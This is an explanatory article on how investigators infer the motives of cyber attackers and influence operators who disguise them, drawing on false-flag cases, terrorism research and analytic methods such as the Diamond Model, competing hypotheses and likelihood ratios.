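# Inferring Attackers' Motives When They Lie About Them

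## What does it mean to infer an attacker's motive?

After a break-in on a computer network or the discovery of a covert campaign to sway opinion, investigators want to know who did it and why. Attribution means establishing which people carried out an operation and which organisation or state, if any, was behind them, while inferring motive means establishing their reasons. Police forces, intelligence agencies, security companies and social media platforms do both. The answers determine practical matters such as whether detectives or diplomats handle the case and what the victim should expect next.

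Attackers often state or imply a motive. A ransom note implies that they want money. Others may announce a political cause in a manifesto, sometimes in the name of a persona, which is an invented individual or group. The claimed motive may be true, but it can also be a disguise, as when a spy service makes its work look like ordinary crime. Investigators therefore weigh it against the rest of the evidence.

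### The basic kinds of attack

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or server with meaningless traffic until real users cannot reach it. The attacker does not need to break in. Ransomware is malware (hostile software) that locks the victim's files until the victim pays. Many ransomware gangs also copy the files first and run a leak site, a web page where they threaten to publish the files unless the victim pays. A wiper is malware that permanently destroys data. In a hack-and-leak, intruders steal private documents and publish them, usually to embarrass the owner. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shape opinion that hides who is behind it, for instance through a network of fake accounts. It may involve no hacking.

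An attacker's technique alone does not establish the motive. A wiper that displays a ransom note looks much like ransomware until somebody finds that no decryption key exists. Theft of documents looks like spying until the documents turn up online. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) describes a Russian group, called Ember Bear by some security companies, that appears to break into institutions mainly to steal data for campaigns to undermine public trust in them.

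### Four questions about one break-in

People who ask "who was behind it?" usually want to know four things: who typed the commands, who directed them, what they wanted, and what happened. An invented case shows how easily one of these questions can be answered without answering the others.

Staff at Norlund Freight, a shipping agent in a northern port, arrive one Monday to find 400 computers locked and a note on every screen demanding $2 million. Ten days later, some of the firm's e-mails appear on a leak site. Nobody in the story knows all of the following facts. A freelance hacker named Tomas carried out the attack. A colonel in a foreign military intelligence service had hired him through a middleman to copy the cargo records of one Norlund customer, an arms maker, and told him to lock the computers afterwards so that the theft would look like ordinary crime. Tomas could keep any ransom.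 Because the locked computers also held the schedule for the port's cranes, the port shut for three days, which neither Tomas nor the colonel had foreseen.

Suppose the police trace an old e-mail address and arrest Tomas. They now know who typed the commands, but perhaps little else, because Tomas dealt only with a nickname in a chat window and sincerely believes he was working for a gang. Suppose instead that a friendly intelligence agency intercepts a call in which the colonel asks for progress on "the freight job". The agency knows who directed the operation, but not who typed the commands or what the job was for. Norlund's own technicians might learn more about its purpose. If they recover the intruder's search history and see that he searched thousands of folders for one customer's name before he locked anything, they can reasonably conclude that he came for that customer's records.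 They could not tell whether a rival manufacturer, a government or a journalist wanted them.

The port authority, meanwhile, knows to the hour how long the cranes stood still, but nothing more. Even what happened can remain unknown. If the locking destroyed the firm's logs, Norlund may never learn whether other customers' records were also taken.

The ransom note in this story is accurate about Tomas, who wanted the money, but not about the colonel, who did not care about it. An operation with two or more real motives has a mixed motive, and there is no single answer to whether its ransom note is genuine.

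### Motive, intent and effect

Motive is why someone acts, intent is the result they aim for, and effect is the result they produce. The colonel's motive was military advantage, his intent was to get a copy of the cargo records, and the effects included a closed port.

One intent can serve many motives. A person who steals the design of a jet engine may mean to sell it, build it, or look for its weak points before a war. One motive can also lead to many intents, since someone who wants money can lock files, drain accounts or hire out as a hacker. Tim Casey, a risk adviser at the chipmaker Intel, lists motivation, intent, objective and outcome separately in a catalogue of attacker types. The original 2007 catalogue had no entry for motivation, because Intel's team assumed that its defences would be the same whether an attacker wanted fame or money, but using the catalogue changed their minds.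 In *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense*, Casey (2015) explains that criminals after profit will generally take only what they can turn into cash, attackers after fame ignore anything the public will not notice, and a spy with a patriotic cause may work quietly for years. Motive therefore helps to predict targets and persistence, which is a large part of why analysts infer it.

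An attacker may fail to cause damage they wanted, or cause damage they did not want. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) gives the example of Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, where malware known as Shamoon disabled 30,000 workstations in August 2012. Executives suspected that the attackers had also tried and failed to sabotage the systems that control oil production. An intruder who is only exploring an unfamiliar network can also break something by accident. Rid and Buchanan point out that the same minor power cut might be a warning shot, a failed attempt at something much larger, or a blunder during reconnaissance.

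The damage an attack causes can be a clue to its motive even when the attacker lies. By one account, a rule of thumb is that saboteurs try to maximise direct costs to the victim, while spies try to avoid them because a victim who notices nothing can be robbed again. The rule would have misled Norlund Freight, where a spy ordered conspicuous damage as cover.

### The usual motives

Most investigators sort motives into some version of six groups: money, espionage, sabotage, ideology, influence, and personal reasons such as status or revenge. The official lists differ. OASIS Open (2025), a standards body, maintains STIX, a format organisations use to share information about attackers, and its suggested vocabulary has ten motivations. VERIS, a scheme for coding security incidents, has a different set, which Patrick Maroney reproduced in a message to a standards mailing list. The table shows the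 approximate equivalents of the six groups in each list.

| Motive | What the attacker is after | Closest terms in STIX (OASIS Open) | Closest terms in VERIS (Maroney) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Ransoms, stolen funds, fees for hacking to order | personal-gain | Financial |
| Espionage | Secrets of a state or a company | organizational-gain, dominance | Espionage |
| Sabotage | Damage to the victim's systems or work | dominance, revenge | Grudge, if personal |
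| Ideology | Service to a cause | ideology | Ideology |
| Influence | A change in what the public believes | none | none |
| Personal reasons | Status, thrills, curiosity, revenge | notoriety, personal-satisfaction, revenge | Fun, Grudge |

Both lists also cover people who act under threat (coercion in STIX, fear in VERIS) and people who do harm by mistake.

The STIX column has gaps because espionage, sabotage and influence are, strictly speaking, intents, which name a result but not what the result is for. Calling them motives works well enough when the sponsor is a known government, whose reasons one can guess. It works badly when the sponsor is unknown, because "the motive was espionage" sounds like an answer but leaves out who wanted the secret and why.

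A motive also does not identify a type of attacker. Attackers who want money are often criminals, but Adamov and Carlsson note that North Korea, under heavy sanctions, uses state hackers to rob banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. An attack that seems ideological may come from a government using a group of supposed hacktivists, people who hack to advance a political or religious cause, as a front.

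Casey reports that an organisation's motive often differs from that of the person doing its work, which surprised the Intel team. A clerk at a data-theft company, for example, may be there for the salary. The organisation's motive largely determines the targets, while the individual's motive shapes what that person does once inside a target, sometimes regardless of the employer's wishes. Casey suspects that this is why earlier attempts to assign a single motive to an organisation predicted its attacks poorly.

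### Levels of attribution

Rid and Buchanan describe attribution as a process on three levels, and they object to treating an attack as simply "attributed" or not. On the technical level, forensic specialists ask how the attacker got in, with what code, and from which servers. On the operational level, analysts combine those findings with other information, including the political situation, to work out what kind of operation it was and what kind of attacker could mount it. On the strategic level, senior analysts and officials ask who is responsible, why they did it, and what to do about it. Work moves in both directions between the levels. For example, a political tip-off can send technicians looking for an intrusion that nobody has noticed.

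The familiar distinction between machine, operator and sponsor comes from Lin (2016), whose *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* separates the computer that launched the attack, the person who pressed the keys, and the party ultimately responsible. Which of these an investigator needs to identify depends on the purpose. A network administrator who wants to stop an attack in progress may need only the machine, a prosecutor needs a person, and a foreign ministry needs the responsible party.

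Knowing one rung need not reveal the next. Lin also argues that the top rung differs in kind from the others. In his invented example, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime gang attacks an American military computer from a keyboard in Greece. The head of the gang recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence, who complained about that facility without mentioning hacking. A reader who knows all these facts can still make a plausible case against Greece, China, the gang or Russia. Choosing among them takes a legal and political judgement about what counts as responsibility, which more forensic work would not supply.

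Investigators are sometimes surer of an attack's sponsor than of the people who carried it out. In 2013 Mandiant, a security company, published a report on a group it called APT1, which had spied on companies for years. Lin writes that Mandiant's evidence about the machines was blocks of internet addresses in Shanghai and keyboards set to simplified Chinese. Mandiant could also follow several online personas, but it was much less sure of the real names behind them. It asserted high confidence that the sponsor was the Chinese army's Unit 61398, while conceding that some other secret, well-funded organisation might be doing the same work just outside the unit's gates.

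Something similar happened with WhisperGate, a destructive attack on Ukrainian government systems in January 2022. Adamov and Carlsson recount that security researchers agreed that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, was responsible, but disagreed about which part of it. ESET, a security company, linked the attack, with varying confidence, to the unit known as Sandworm. In September 2024 US prosecutors unsealed charges against five officers of a different unit, 29155, and one Russian civilian. The investigative outlet The Insider later reported that the civilian's father had carried out the unit's campaigns. The identity of the people who carried out the attack is therefore still in dispute, although hardly anyone disputes that the GRU sponsored it.

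These statements carry different weight. The statements from Mandiant and ESET are company assessments that no court has examined. An indictment is a formal accusation by prosecutors who believe they can prove it, but the accused may never stand trial. Only a conviction means that a court has found the case proved, and even then the court has usually ruled on what the defendant did and treated motive as background.

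### Why motive is usually the least certain

Rid and Buchanan expect uncertainty to grow as the questions move from the technical to the political. Analysts can use log files to determine how an intruder got in, but they can only approach the question of why by forming hypotheses and testing them. "Exploit code rarely reveals motivation", Rid and Buchanan write. The evidence that would reveal it, such as a recorded call between the people who ordered the intrusion, lies outside the victim's network. Intelligence agencies sometimes have access to it, but private companies seldom do.

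Analysts can sometimes infer a motive before they identify the attacker. Rid and Buchanan mention an operation called Ouroboros whose code contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", from which an analyst could learn a good deal about what the operators were looking for. They also acknowledge that a financial motive is easier to recognise than a political one. A thief has to move the proceeds, and an investigator can follow them. A demand for payment is weaker evidence of a financial motive than theft, because an attacker can easily write one without wanting the money.

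Inferring motive can also become circular, because analysts use apparent motive as evidence of identity. In 2020, intruders used updates from the software company SolarWinds to reach US government agencies. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (Rani, Saha and Shukla, 2024) lists the fit between the intruders' intelligence-gathering and the known aims of a Russian state group among the reasons for blaming that group. This is sound when other evidence, such as similar code, points to the same group, as it did in this case. But an analyst who then cites the group's identity to explain the motive is using the apparent motive as evidence for itself.

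Prejudice can also distort inferences about motive. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators discovering that the group that claimed the Aramco attack consisted of a few local Shia activists. The investigators might jump to the conclusion that Iran had given the orders, even if the evidence did not support it. They would then have identified the attackers correctly but misjudged their motive, and nothing on the damaged computers would reveal the mistake.

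Published reports often state who carried out an attack and why in one sentence, under a single confidence label. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, the security company's guide to its own wording, reserves "high confidence" for judgements that rest on sound argument and consistent, high-quality reporting from several sources, with few gaps. A company can meet that standard for the claim that a certain unit carried out an attack without comparable evidence of the motive, so these labels need careful reading.

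## Why would an attacker misstate a motive?

Once an operation comes to light, the attackers can keep quiet, give their real motive or give a false one. Keeping quiet takes the least effort. Lying takes work, because someone has to write a manifesto, open online accounts and keep the story straight. It is also risky, since investigators may expose the lie later. An attacker who lies therefore presumably expects to gain something from it.

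### What a lie can gain

Governments mainly gain deniability by misstating a motive, meaning they can disown the attack. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) distinguishes this from the victim's uncertainty about who attacked. An attacker can keep deniability even when the victim is sure. Few people doubted that the unmarked soldiers who appeared in Ukraine in 2014 came from Russia, but Russia could still deny sending them.

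Sukin and Hedgecock tested how deniability affects retaliation by giving 735 cadets at the US Military Academy a story in which attackers crossed into Somalia and caused casualties among American soldiers and Somali civilians. They varied the attacker (the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor) and the method (an armed attack or a cyberattack), then asked each cadet to choose a response. The cadets escalated more often after the more deniable attacks, but the responses they chose were milder. Escalation rose partly because of the scoring. Striking Iran in reply to an attack by insurgents it sponsored counted as escalation, whereas an armed attack by the Iranian army itself left the cadets little room to escalate. A state planning to disguise its attack would care about the milder responses. The cadets chose these even though 58% of those who read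 about insurgents with no named sponsor guessed that a state was behind them.

A false motive can also gain the attacker time. *Responding to uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023), an earlier survey experiment, found that the certainty and timing of an attribution affect public support for retaliation, so a lie that is believed for a few months may be enough. The lie can also mislead the victim's staff in the first days. In the invented Norlund Freight case, a colonel's hired hacker locked the shipping agent's computers. If the staff believe the ransom note, they will restore files and argue about payment, and may never ask which customer's records the intruder read.

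Other lies steer the blame towards a particular party. Maurer (2017), in *When States Pretend to Be Terrorists or Hacktivists in Cyberspace*, reserves the term "false flag" for attackers who impersonate someone who really exists, because the victim may then retaliate against an innocent party. Izycki and da Silva (2025), in *Is There Real Hacktivism?*, use the term more widely, for any state operation that poses as hacktivism. Maurer adds that a state may want a capable adversary to see through its disguise. Few governments can attribute an attack with high confidence, so a thin disguise can send that adversary a message while everyone else stays confused.

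An invented identity can also make an operation more frightening or more sympathetic than the truth would. Maurer imagines state hackers who claim an attack in the name of Islamic State. Izycki and da Silva argue that by the mid-2010s hacktivists were known for acting from "pure" political conviction, and that states used this reputation to make their own operations more credible. Readers would question a foreign spy service's reasons for publishing a minister's e-mails, but would see the same leak from idealistic hackers as a public service. Izycki and da Silva also point out that ordinary espionage gains nothing from this disguise, because spies do not want publicity.

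Criminals also have legal reasons to lie. Victims may break the law by paying a gang under government sanctions, so the gang can earn more under a new name. An intruder whom the police catch inside someone else's network has a reason to claim to be a well-meaning security researcher.

### What the truth can gain

Attackers who deny an operation give up the recruits, donations and reputation that credit for it can bring. In *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace*, the political scientists Poznansky and Perkoski (2016) explain when attackers gain more from claiming credit than from staying hidden. Hackers need secrecy while they plan and break in, because a forewarned victim would fix the vulnerability. Whether to claim the attack afterwards is a separate, political choice, which depends first on whether the attacker needs the victim to do something. Spies don't need the victim to act, and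 claiming an operation would only put their access at risk. A state trying to coerce a rival has reason to claim its attacks, because its threats of future attacks are more believable if the rival knows who carried out the past ones. It can claim them publicly, which also impresses onlookers, or privately, which lets the rival give in without losing face.

Blackmail is an exception, because a victim can only comply with a demand that the attacker actually makes. Blackmailers can therefore lie much more freely about who they are than about what they want. In 2014 hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace broke into Sony and demanded that it not release *The Interview*, a film about assassinating North Korea's leader. North Korea, the main suspect, denied involvement. If the suspicion is right, the hackers lied about their identity but sincerely wanted the film withheld. They did not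 need a real name behind the threat, because Sony knew that they had its e-mails and financial records, and Poznansky and Perkoski judge that the coercion partly succeeded.

The type of attacker matters too. Political groups outside government have to prove that they can carry out their threats, and their scattered members are hard to punish. The Syrian Electronic Army, for example, put its logo on the websites it broke into. States have less need to prove their abilities and more reason to fear reprisals. Poznansky and Perkoski expect criminals to stay hidden, but this part of their argument fits ransomware poorly. Many ransomware gangs now run leak sites under their own brands, because victims are more willing to pay a gang that has kept its word before.

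The pair developed the argument in a later journal article, which UConn's *Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks* summarises. There Perkoski applies it to Russia's alleged interference in the 2016 US election. He reasons that Russia wanted to influence events and had no cause to advertise, so claiming credit would have gained it little and made a firm American response easier. Brown and Fazal (2021), in *#SorryNotSorry*, observe that governments accused of a cyber operation typically neither confirm nor deny it, which keeps the crisis from growing while leaving open the possibility that they did it.

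### Seven disguises

These incentives produce a small number of recurring disguises. The mining example in the table is invented.

| Disguise | Example | Main gain |
|---|---|---|
| State as activist | Handala, a self-described pro-Palestinian group that security companies link to Iranian intelligence | Deniability, sympathy |
| State as criminal | NotPetya, a 2017 wiper with a ransom note, which the US and British governments blame on the Russian military | Deniability, delay |
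| State as another state | Olympic Destroyer, malware that hit the 2018 Winter Olympics and imitated North Korean code; US prosecutors have charged Russian officers | Blame on a rival |
| Criminal as activist | A gang that holds a mining company's files to ransom and signs itself as an environmental group | Sympathy |
| Business as political movement | Website owners in Veles, North Macedonia, who ran pro-Trump stories in 2016 for the advertising income | Readers, revenue |
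| Foreigner as local | Staff of Russia's Internet Research Agency who, US prosecutors alleged in 2018, posed as American activists online | Trust |
| Attacker as security researcher | Hackers whom Google linked to North Korea in 2021 and who befriended real researchers by posing as colleagues | Access, legal cover |

Some of these disguises hide the attacker's motive, and others hide only the attacker's identity. The website owners in Veles wanted money and pretended to want a political result. A foreigner who poses as a local voter may want the same political result that the persona argues for. A state that poses as a ransomware gang hides both its identity and its motive.

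### When a claim is evidence

A claimed motive is useful evidence only if an attacker with a different motive would have been less likely to state it. Economists call a message that places no burden on the sender "cheap talk". A "costly signal" is an act so burdensome for a liar that only honest senders find it worthwhile.

Suppose a hundred similar attacks hit energy companies in one year. Criminal gangs carry out 70, genuine activists 20 and state services 10. In every case the attackers steal files, and the company would pay $1 million to keep them private. Every attacker also posts a message claiming that the theft was for the climate, because doing so takes almost no effort and might help. An investigator who put the chance that the attackers were activists at 20% should therefore still put it at 20% after reading the message.

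Now suppose investigators start believing the message only if the attackers refuse the money. The table shows what each kind of attacker gains from taking or refusing it, with reputation converted into dollars.

| Attacker | Takes the ransom, and investigators reject the claim | Refuses the ransom, and investigators accept the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal gang | $1 million | $300,000 (a gentler police response) |
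| Genuine activists | $200,000 (the ransom, less the support it would cost them) | $500,000 (credit for the cause) |
| State service | $1 million | $5 million (no sanctions) |

The gangs take the ransom because it is worth more to them than the disguise, while the activists and the states refuse it. A refusal therefore rules out the gangs and leaves 20 activists and 10 states. This raises the chance that the claim is true from 20% to 67%, but it also raises the chance that a state is behind the attack from 10% to 33%. A government can easily afford to refuse the ransom if it is after something more valuable.

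Real attackers do not fall into such clear types, and investigators can only guess at their payoffs. Investigators can still use the example by asking, of any gesture of sincerity, how much each suspect would have had to give up to make it.

### Who claims terrorist attacks

Most research on claims of responsibility concerns terrorism. The usual theory treats terrorist violence as a costly signal, by which a group shows an enemy what it will suffer for ignoring the group's demands. One would therefore expect groups to claim their attacks. But Kearns, Conlon and Young (2014), in *Lying About Terrorism*, note that over half of attacks have no credible claim. According to American University's summary of the paper, *Terrorists Strategically Avoid Credit for Attacks* (2014), groups claimed 61% of attacks in the 1970s but only 14.5% from the late 1990s through 2004. In the Global Terrorism Database,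 a catalogue of attacks worldwide, the share was 12.4% for 1998 to 2011.

Kearns and colleagues describe four lies that can serve a group's interests. In a false claim, the group takes credit for someone else's attack, perhaps because it is weaker than it wants to appear. In a false flag, it carries out an attack and blames a rival. In what they call the hot-potato problem, it blames a rival for an attack it did not commit. In a lie of omission, it carries out an attack and says nothing.

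The percentages mainly show how often groups stay silent. They do not show how often a group that speaks is lying, because the database includes claims by groups whose guilt nobody has established. Calling silence a lie is also a stretch, since a silent group gives no false reason, and silence does not always hide the culprit. In *When to take credit for terrorism?*, Kearns (2019) studied attacks in 160 countries between 1998 and 2016 and found that about half of the unclaimed ones had still been attributed to a specific group. Claims were more common after suicide attacks and where groups competed with one another.

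In *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming*, Abrahms and Conrad (2016) attribute unclaimed attacks to a conflict inside the groups. Leaders tend to know that killing civilians loses them support, so they don't claim responsibility when recruits, who have less experience and fewer resources, attack civilians anyway. In a sample of nearly 28,000 attacks, groups claimed over 16% of those on government and military targets and 12% of those on civilians. The difference persists when Abrahms and Conrad control for other factors, such as the number of deaths, but it is small. Groups also leave most attacks on government and military targets unclaimed, so the theory explains only part of why attacks go unclaimed.

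A leader's public plea to spare civilians could itself be insincere. Abrahms and Conrad answer that al-Qaeda's leaders made the same plea in private letters, which US forces found at Osama bin Laden's house in 2011. The leaders had much less reason to pretend in those letters.

### How far this carries over to hacking

The conflict between leaders and recruits has a close parallel in hacking, where a sponsor can disown a hired hacker by saying the hacker went too far, which is sometimes true. The percentages do not apply to hacking, though, because a bomb in a market is public whether or not anyone claims it, while much hacking is espionage, which succeeds by going unnoticed.

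Attackers also differ in how much reputation they have to lose. An established terrorist group can lose supporters by claiming an unpopular attack. A persona created last week has no supporters, so its operators can boast of shutting down a hospital without that risk. Governments and long-lived hacktivist groups should therefore share terrorist leaders' reluctance to claim unpopular attacks, but the operators of disposable personas probably won't.

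Researchers also cannot easily check the motives attackers give. Poznansky and Perkoski point out that when an attacker admits responsibility only to the victim, the victim may prefer to keep the secret, and outsiders cannot tell whether a victim who claims not to know the attacker is telling the truth. Perkoski thinks it may take 30 or 40 years, until governments declassify their files, to learn what today's state hackers were doing. Poznansky and Perkoski suggest that the decision to claim credit may be a clue to motive, but they warn against reading intentions directly from behaviour. Attackers can read the same research and adjust their behaviour.

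### When the deception is lawful

The laws of war allow ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation, according to treaty rules quoted by Price (2020). They forbid perfidy, which is inviting an enemy to rely on a legal protection and then betraying that trust, as when soldiers approach under a flag of truce and open fire. Price explains that the ban covers only perfidy that causes death or injury, so a persona used only to steal or wipe data will usually fall outside it. A separate rule bans operators from misusing recognised emblems. *Scenario 15*, a legal analysis from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, discusses this rule alongside perfidy.

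These rules apply only in armed conflict, and Maurer notes that most offensive cyber operations have taken place outside one. Maurer suggests that false flags in those operations could count as permissible ruses unless some other rule forbids them. Even if the disguise is permissible, hacking, extortion and fraud remain crimes under national law, and a state that does serious damage may break other international rules.

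## How do investigators infer a motive that is being hidden?

Investigators who distrust a claimed motive look for evidence that the attacker would have found hard to fake. In *Under False Flag*, Skopik and Pahi (2020) rated how easily an attacker could forge the technical traces left by each stage of an attack. The table extends their approach to evidence from outside the victim's network, in approximate order from easiest to hardest to fake.

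| Evidence | What an attacker must do to fake it | How it can mislead even when genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Words and language settings | Type them | They may come from whoever sold the malware |
| Code fragments | Copy a published sample or buy the tool | Two groups may share a supplier |
| Infrastructure (servers, domains, certificates) | Rent something similar, or break into another group's servers | Criminal services resell all of these |
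| Choice of victims | Attack useless targets or pass up useful ones | Some lures catch whoever happens to click |
| What the attackers did and left undone | Give up money or access, or do unnecessary work | Defenders may have interrupted the attack |
| Money flows | Really pay, or really collect and launder | Spies may want money too |
| Seized records and insiders | Plant lies where nobody was supposed to look | An insider may know only part of the story, or lie for a lighter sentence |

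Attackers can easily make false claims about who they are and what they want. IntelFusions' *Fake APT36 ransomware locks screens but encrypts nothing* (2026) describes a computer that displayed a Pakistani flag, a ransom note and the phrase "pakistanware by APT36", which names a Pakistani state hacking group. Harihara Sudhan of the security company K7 Labs found that the supposed ransomware had encrypted nothing, and concluded that the state branding was not credible. Earlier in the same break-in, the intruders had installed software that mines cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. The mining software is better evidence of motive than the flag because it could earn them money, although K7 Labs could not establish who they were.

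Genuine language clues can mislead too, because they may point to the people who wrote the malware rather than the people using it. The security company JUMPSEC studied malware used by MuddyWater, a hacking group that US and British agencies describe as Iranian government-sponsored in CISA's *Iranian Government-Sponsored Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against Global Government and Commercial Networks*. The code contained Russian phrases, while a server the group used held comments in Farsi. JUMPSEC judged the Russian genuine because it appeared in working parts of the program, such as error messages, and because the program shuts down on computers in Russia and neighbouring countries. Its explanation is that Russian-speaking criminals wrote the malware and MuddyWater bought it.

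The server was stronger evidence. Its operators had left its contents open to anyone, including a history of their commands and lists of Israeli internet addresses to attack. A forger could have planted all this, but only by building a working server, running operations from it and trusting that somebody would find it.

Investigators can infer a motive from who the victims are only if the attackers chose them. In *The Water Is So Muddy That You Can’t See Clearly*, k3yp0d (2026) points out that an attacker who plants malicious links in search results cannot control who clicks on them. Investigators learn more from which of those victims the attackers went on to exploit.

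### The extortion that Rapid7 linked to MuddyWater

The security company Rapid7 investigated a break-in from early 2026 that looked like the work of Chaos, a criminal ransomware service. Such a service supplies the malware, brand and leak site to outside partners, called affiliates, who carry out the attacks. Rapid7's *Muddying the Tracks* (2026) reports that Chaos had claimed 36 victims by late March 2026, mostly in the United States, and had demanded ransoms of up to $300,000.

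The intruders contacted the victim's employees through Microsoft Teams and persuaded them to share their screens. They told the employees to type their passwords into text files and to add the intruders' devices to the login checks. They then installed tools for long-term remote access and a downloader called ms_upd.exe, which fetched a custom backdoor (a program that lets an attacker control a computer remotely). After copying data out of the network, they e-mailed several employees to announce the theft and sent a link for negotiating a ransom. An entry appeared on the Chaos leak site with the victim's name hidden, as is usual there until a countdown ends.

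A second e-mail told recipients to look on their computer desktops for a note with a login for a secure chat. Rapid7 searched every machine and found no note, and the victim's own check found none. The intruders later published the stolen data, which the victim confirmed was real. They never encrypted any files.

Rapid7 concluded that the extortion was probably a disguise for spying. It argued that the ransom demand would have kept defenders busy while the remote-access tools went unnoticed. It linked the operation to MuddyWater with moderate confidence, mainly because of the downloader's code-signing certificate, a digital credential that identifies a program's publisher and makes Windows more likely to run the program. The certificate was in the name "Donald Gay", which security companies had already seen on MuddyWater's malware.

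Some details do not support Rapid7's conclusion. Criminals publish stolen data when a victim refuses to pay, whereas spies usually prefer to keep a theft quiet. The missing note and the absent encryption should also probably count as one piece of evidence, because ransomware normally leaves its note as it locks the files. If the intruders never ran it and sent a standard e-mail instead, there would be no note to find.

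The lack of encryption could also fit an ordinary criminal motive. Rapid7 notes that the backdoor's clumsy design helped security software identify and stop it. A criminal whose tools kept failing might have settled for extortion over the stolen files.

### Mapping the case with the Diamond Model

Analysts often organise such evidence with the Diamond Model, which Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz (2013) set out in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis*. They describe every hostile event as an adversary using a capability over some infrastructure against a victim. These four elements form the corners of a diamond. The analyst works as follows:

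1. Fill in the corners that the evidence supports for one event, and leave the others blank.
2. "Pivot" from a known corner to find related events, for example by searching for other malware that contacted the same server.
3. Arrange the events in order, from the first approach to the final theft, to form a thread.
4. Compare threads from different victims and group those that seem to share an adversary.

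Motive belongs to the relationship between adversary and victim, which the model treats as social and political. The adversary wants something that this victim can supply.

In the Chaos case, Rapid7 knows who belongs in the victim corner, but the public does not. The capability corner contains the downloader and the backdoor, and the infrastructure corner contains the internet domains they contacted. The adversary corner contains only a claim to be Chaos. Rapid7 traced one of the domains to attacks on Israeli and Western organisations in early 2026 that others had linked to MuddyWater. The certificate name also led to MuddyWater.

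However, an analyst can read too much into a shared certificate. Check Point Research's *Iranian MOIS Actors & the Cyber Crime Connection* (2026) found that certificates in the names "Donald Gay" and "Amy Cherne" were used to sign both StageComp, a MuddyWater downloader, and files that deliver CastleLoader, a malware service with many criminal customers. Anyone who treated either name as proof of MuddyWater's involvement would attribute those criminals' attacks to Iran.

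k3yp0d and JUMPSEC disagree about a similar link. A little-known ransomware brand called LeakNet uses the same malware platform as MuddyWater. JUMPSEC treats LeakNet as a separate customer of the platform. k3yp0d suspects that it is an Iranian front, partly because its leak site mocks victims, as earlier fake Iranian gangs did. Mockery is cheap, and real criminals do it too. The Diamond Model helps an analyst find links like these but supplies no rule for deciding how much each one is worth.

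### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Investigators can infer a hidden motive with the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a method that CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised and described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He wanted to counter confirmation bias, the habit of settling on an explanation early and then noticing only what fits it. An analyst using ACH tries to eliminate explanations instead of collecting support for a favourite.

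The method has eight steps. The analyst (1) lists the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who disagree, and (2) lists the evidence, including evidence one would expect but has not found. The analyst then (3) uses a matrix to judge how well each item of evidence fits each explanation, one item at a time. An item that fits every explanation equally well does not help choose among them, however striking it is. The analyst (4) removes such items and reconsiders the explanations, then (5) tentatively favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

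Applied to the Chaos case, the matrix might look like this. The ratings are illustrative, not Rapid7's.

| Evidence | A criminal affiliate of Chaos | MuddyWater, spying, with extortion as cover | MuddyWater, spying and also wanting the ransom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion e-mails | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Fake technical support over Teams | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Publication of real data | Fits | Fits less well | Fits |
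| No encryption | Fits less well | Fits | Fits less well |
| Downloader and certificate linked to MuddyWater | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits |

The first two rows don't help distinguish the explanations. Rapid7 counts the Teams approach as a sign of MuddyWater, but it also reports that Chaos attackers impersonate technical support and talk victims into granting remote access. The last row provides most of the evidence for telling a criminal from MuddyWater, but it doesn't show whether a spy used extortion only as cover or also wanted the money.

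The remaining steps are to (6) check how far the conclusion depends on one or two items of evidence, (7) report the likelihood of every explanation, and (8) name future events that would change the assessment. Here the conclusion depends heavily on the last row. It would weaken if somebody found a criminal gang using the same downloader. The mixed motive would become much more likely if investigators traced a ransom payment to a MuddyWater operator's own wallet.

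Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is popular in intelligence agencies, but experiments have given it little support. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or not on a problem with known correct probabilities. The analysts trained in ACH did not follow all its steps. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

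Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) reported a similar experiment in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*. The ACH group was better at recognising which information was useful, but the untrained group gave slightly more accurate probabilities. Accuracy improved much more when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up properly and then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%.

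The ACH matrix has no natural place for how common each explanation was to begin with. Analysts can also easily count related clues twice by entering them on separate rows, as they might with the missing note and the absent encryption. Using explicit probabilities does not prevent analysts from ignoring base rates or double-counting clues, but it makes both mistakes easier to notice.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

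A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. If attackers skip encryption in 90% of state-run extortion cases and 40% of criminal ones, the likelihood ratio when encryption is missing is 90/40, or 2.25 in favour of a state. An analyst multiplies this ratio by the odds, before seeing the evidence, that a state rather than a criminal group was responsible (the "prior" odds).

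The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that states run 3% of cases like this one, and that malware with a MuddyWater-linked certificate turns up in half of the state-run cases. If it turns up in only 1% of criminal cases, the likelihood ratio is 50. If criminals can buy the same certificates, so that it turns up in 10% of their cases, the ratio is 5. The table applies these figures to 1,000 cases.

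| Evidence so far | State-run cases | Criminal cases | Chance that a state is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 970 | 3% |
| No encryption | 27 | 388 | 6.5% |
| No encryption, and a certificate that criminals rarely have | 13.5 | 3.9 | 78% |
| No encryption, and a certificate that criminals can buy | 13.5 | 38.8 | 26% |

The missing encryption makes the case look odd but barely changes the answer, while the certificate changes it a great deal. Whether a state is the likely culprit depends on who else could have obtained such a certificate, which nobody can learn from the victim's network.

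The multiplication also assumes that the two clues are independent once we know whether the attacker is a criminal or a state. For that to hold, criminals who skip encryption must be no more likely than other criminals to have such a certificate, and the same must be true of states. The assumption would be false if, say, the certificate seller's main customers were gangs that only steal data.

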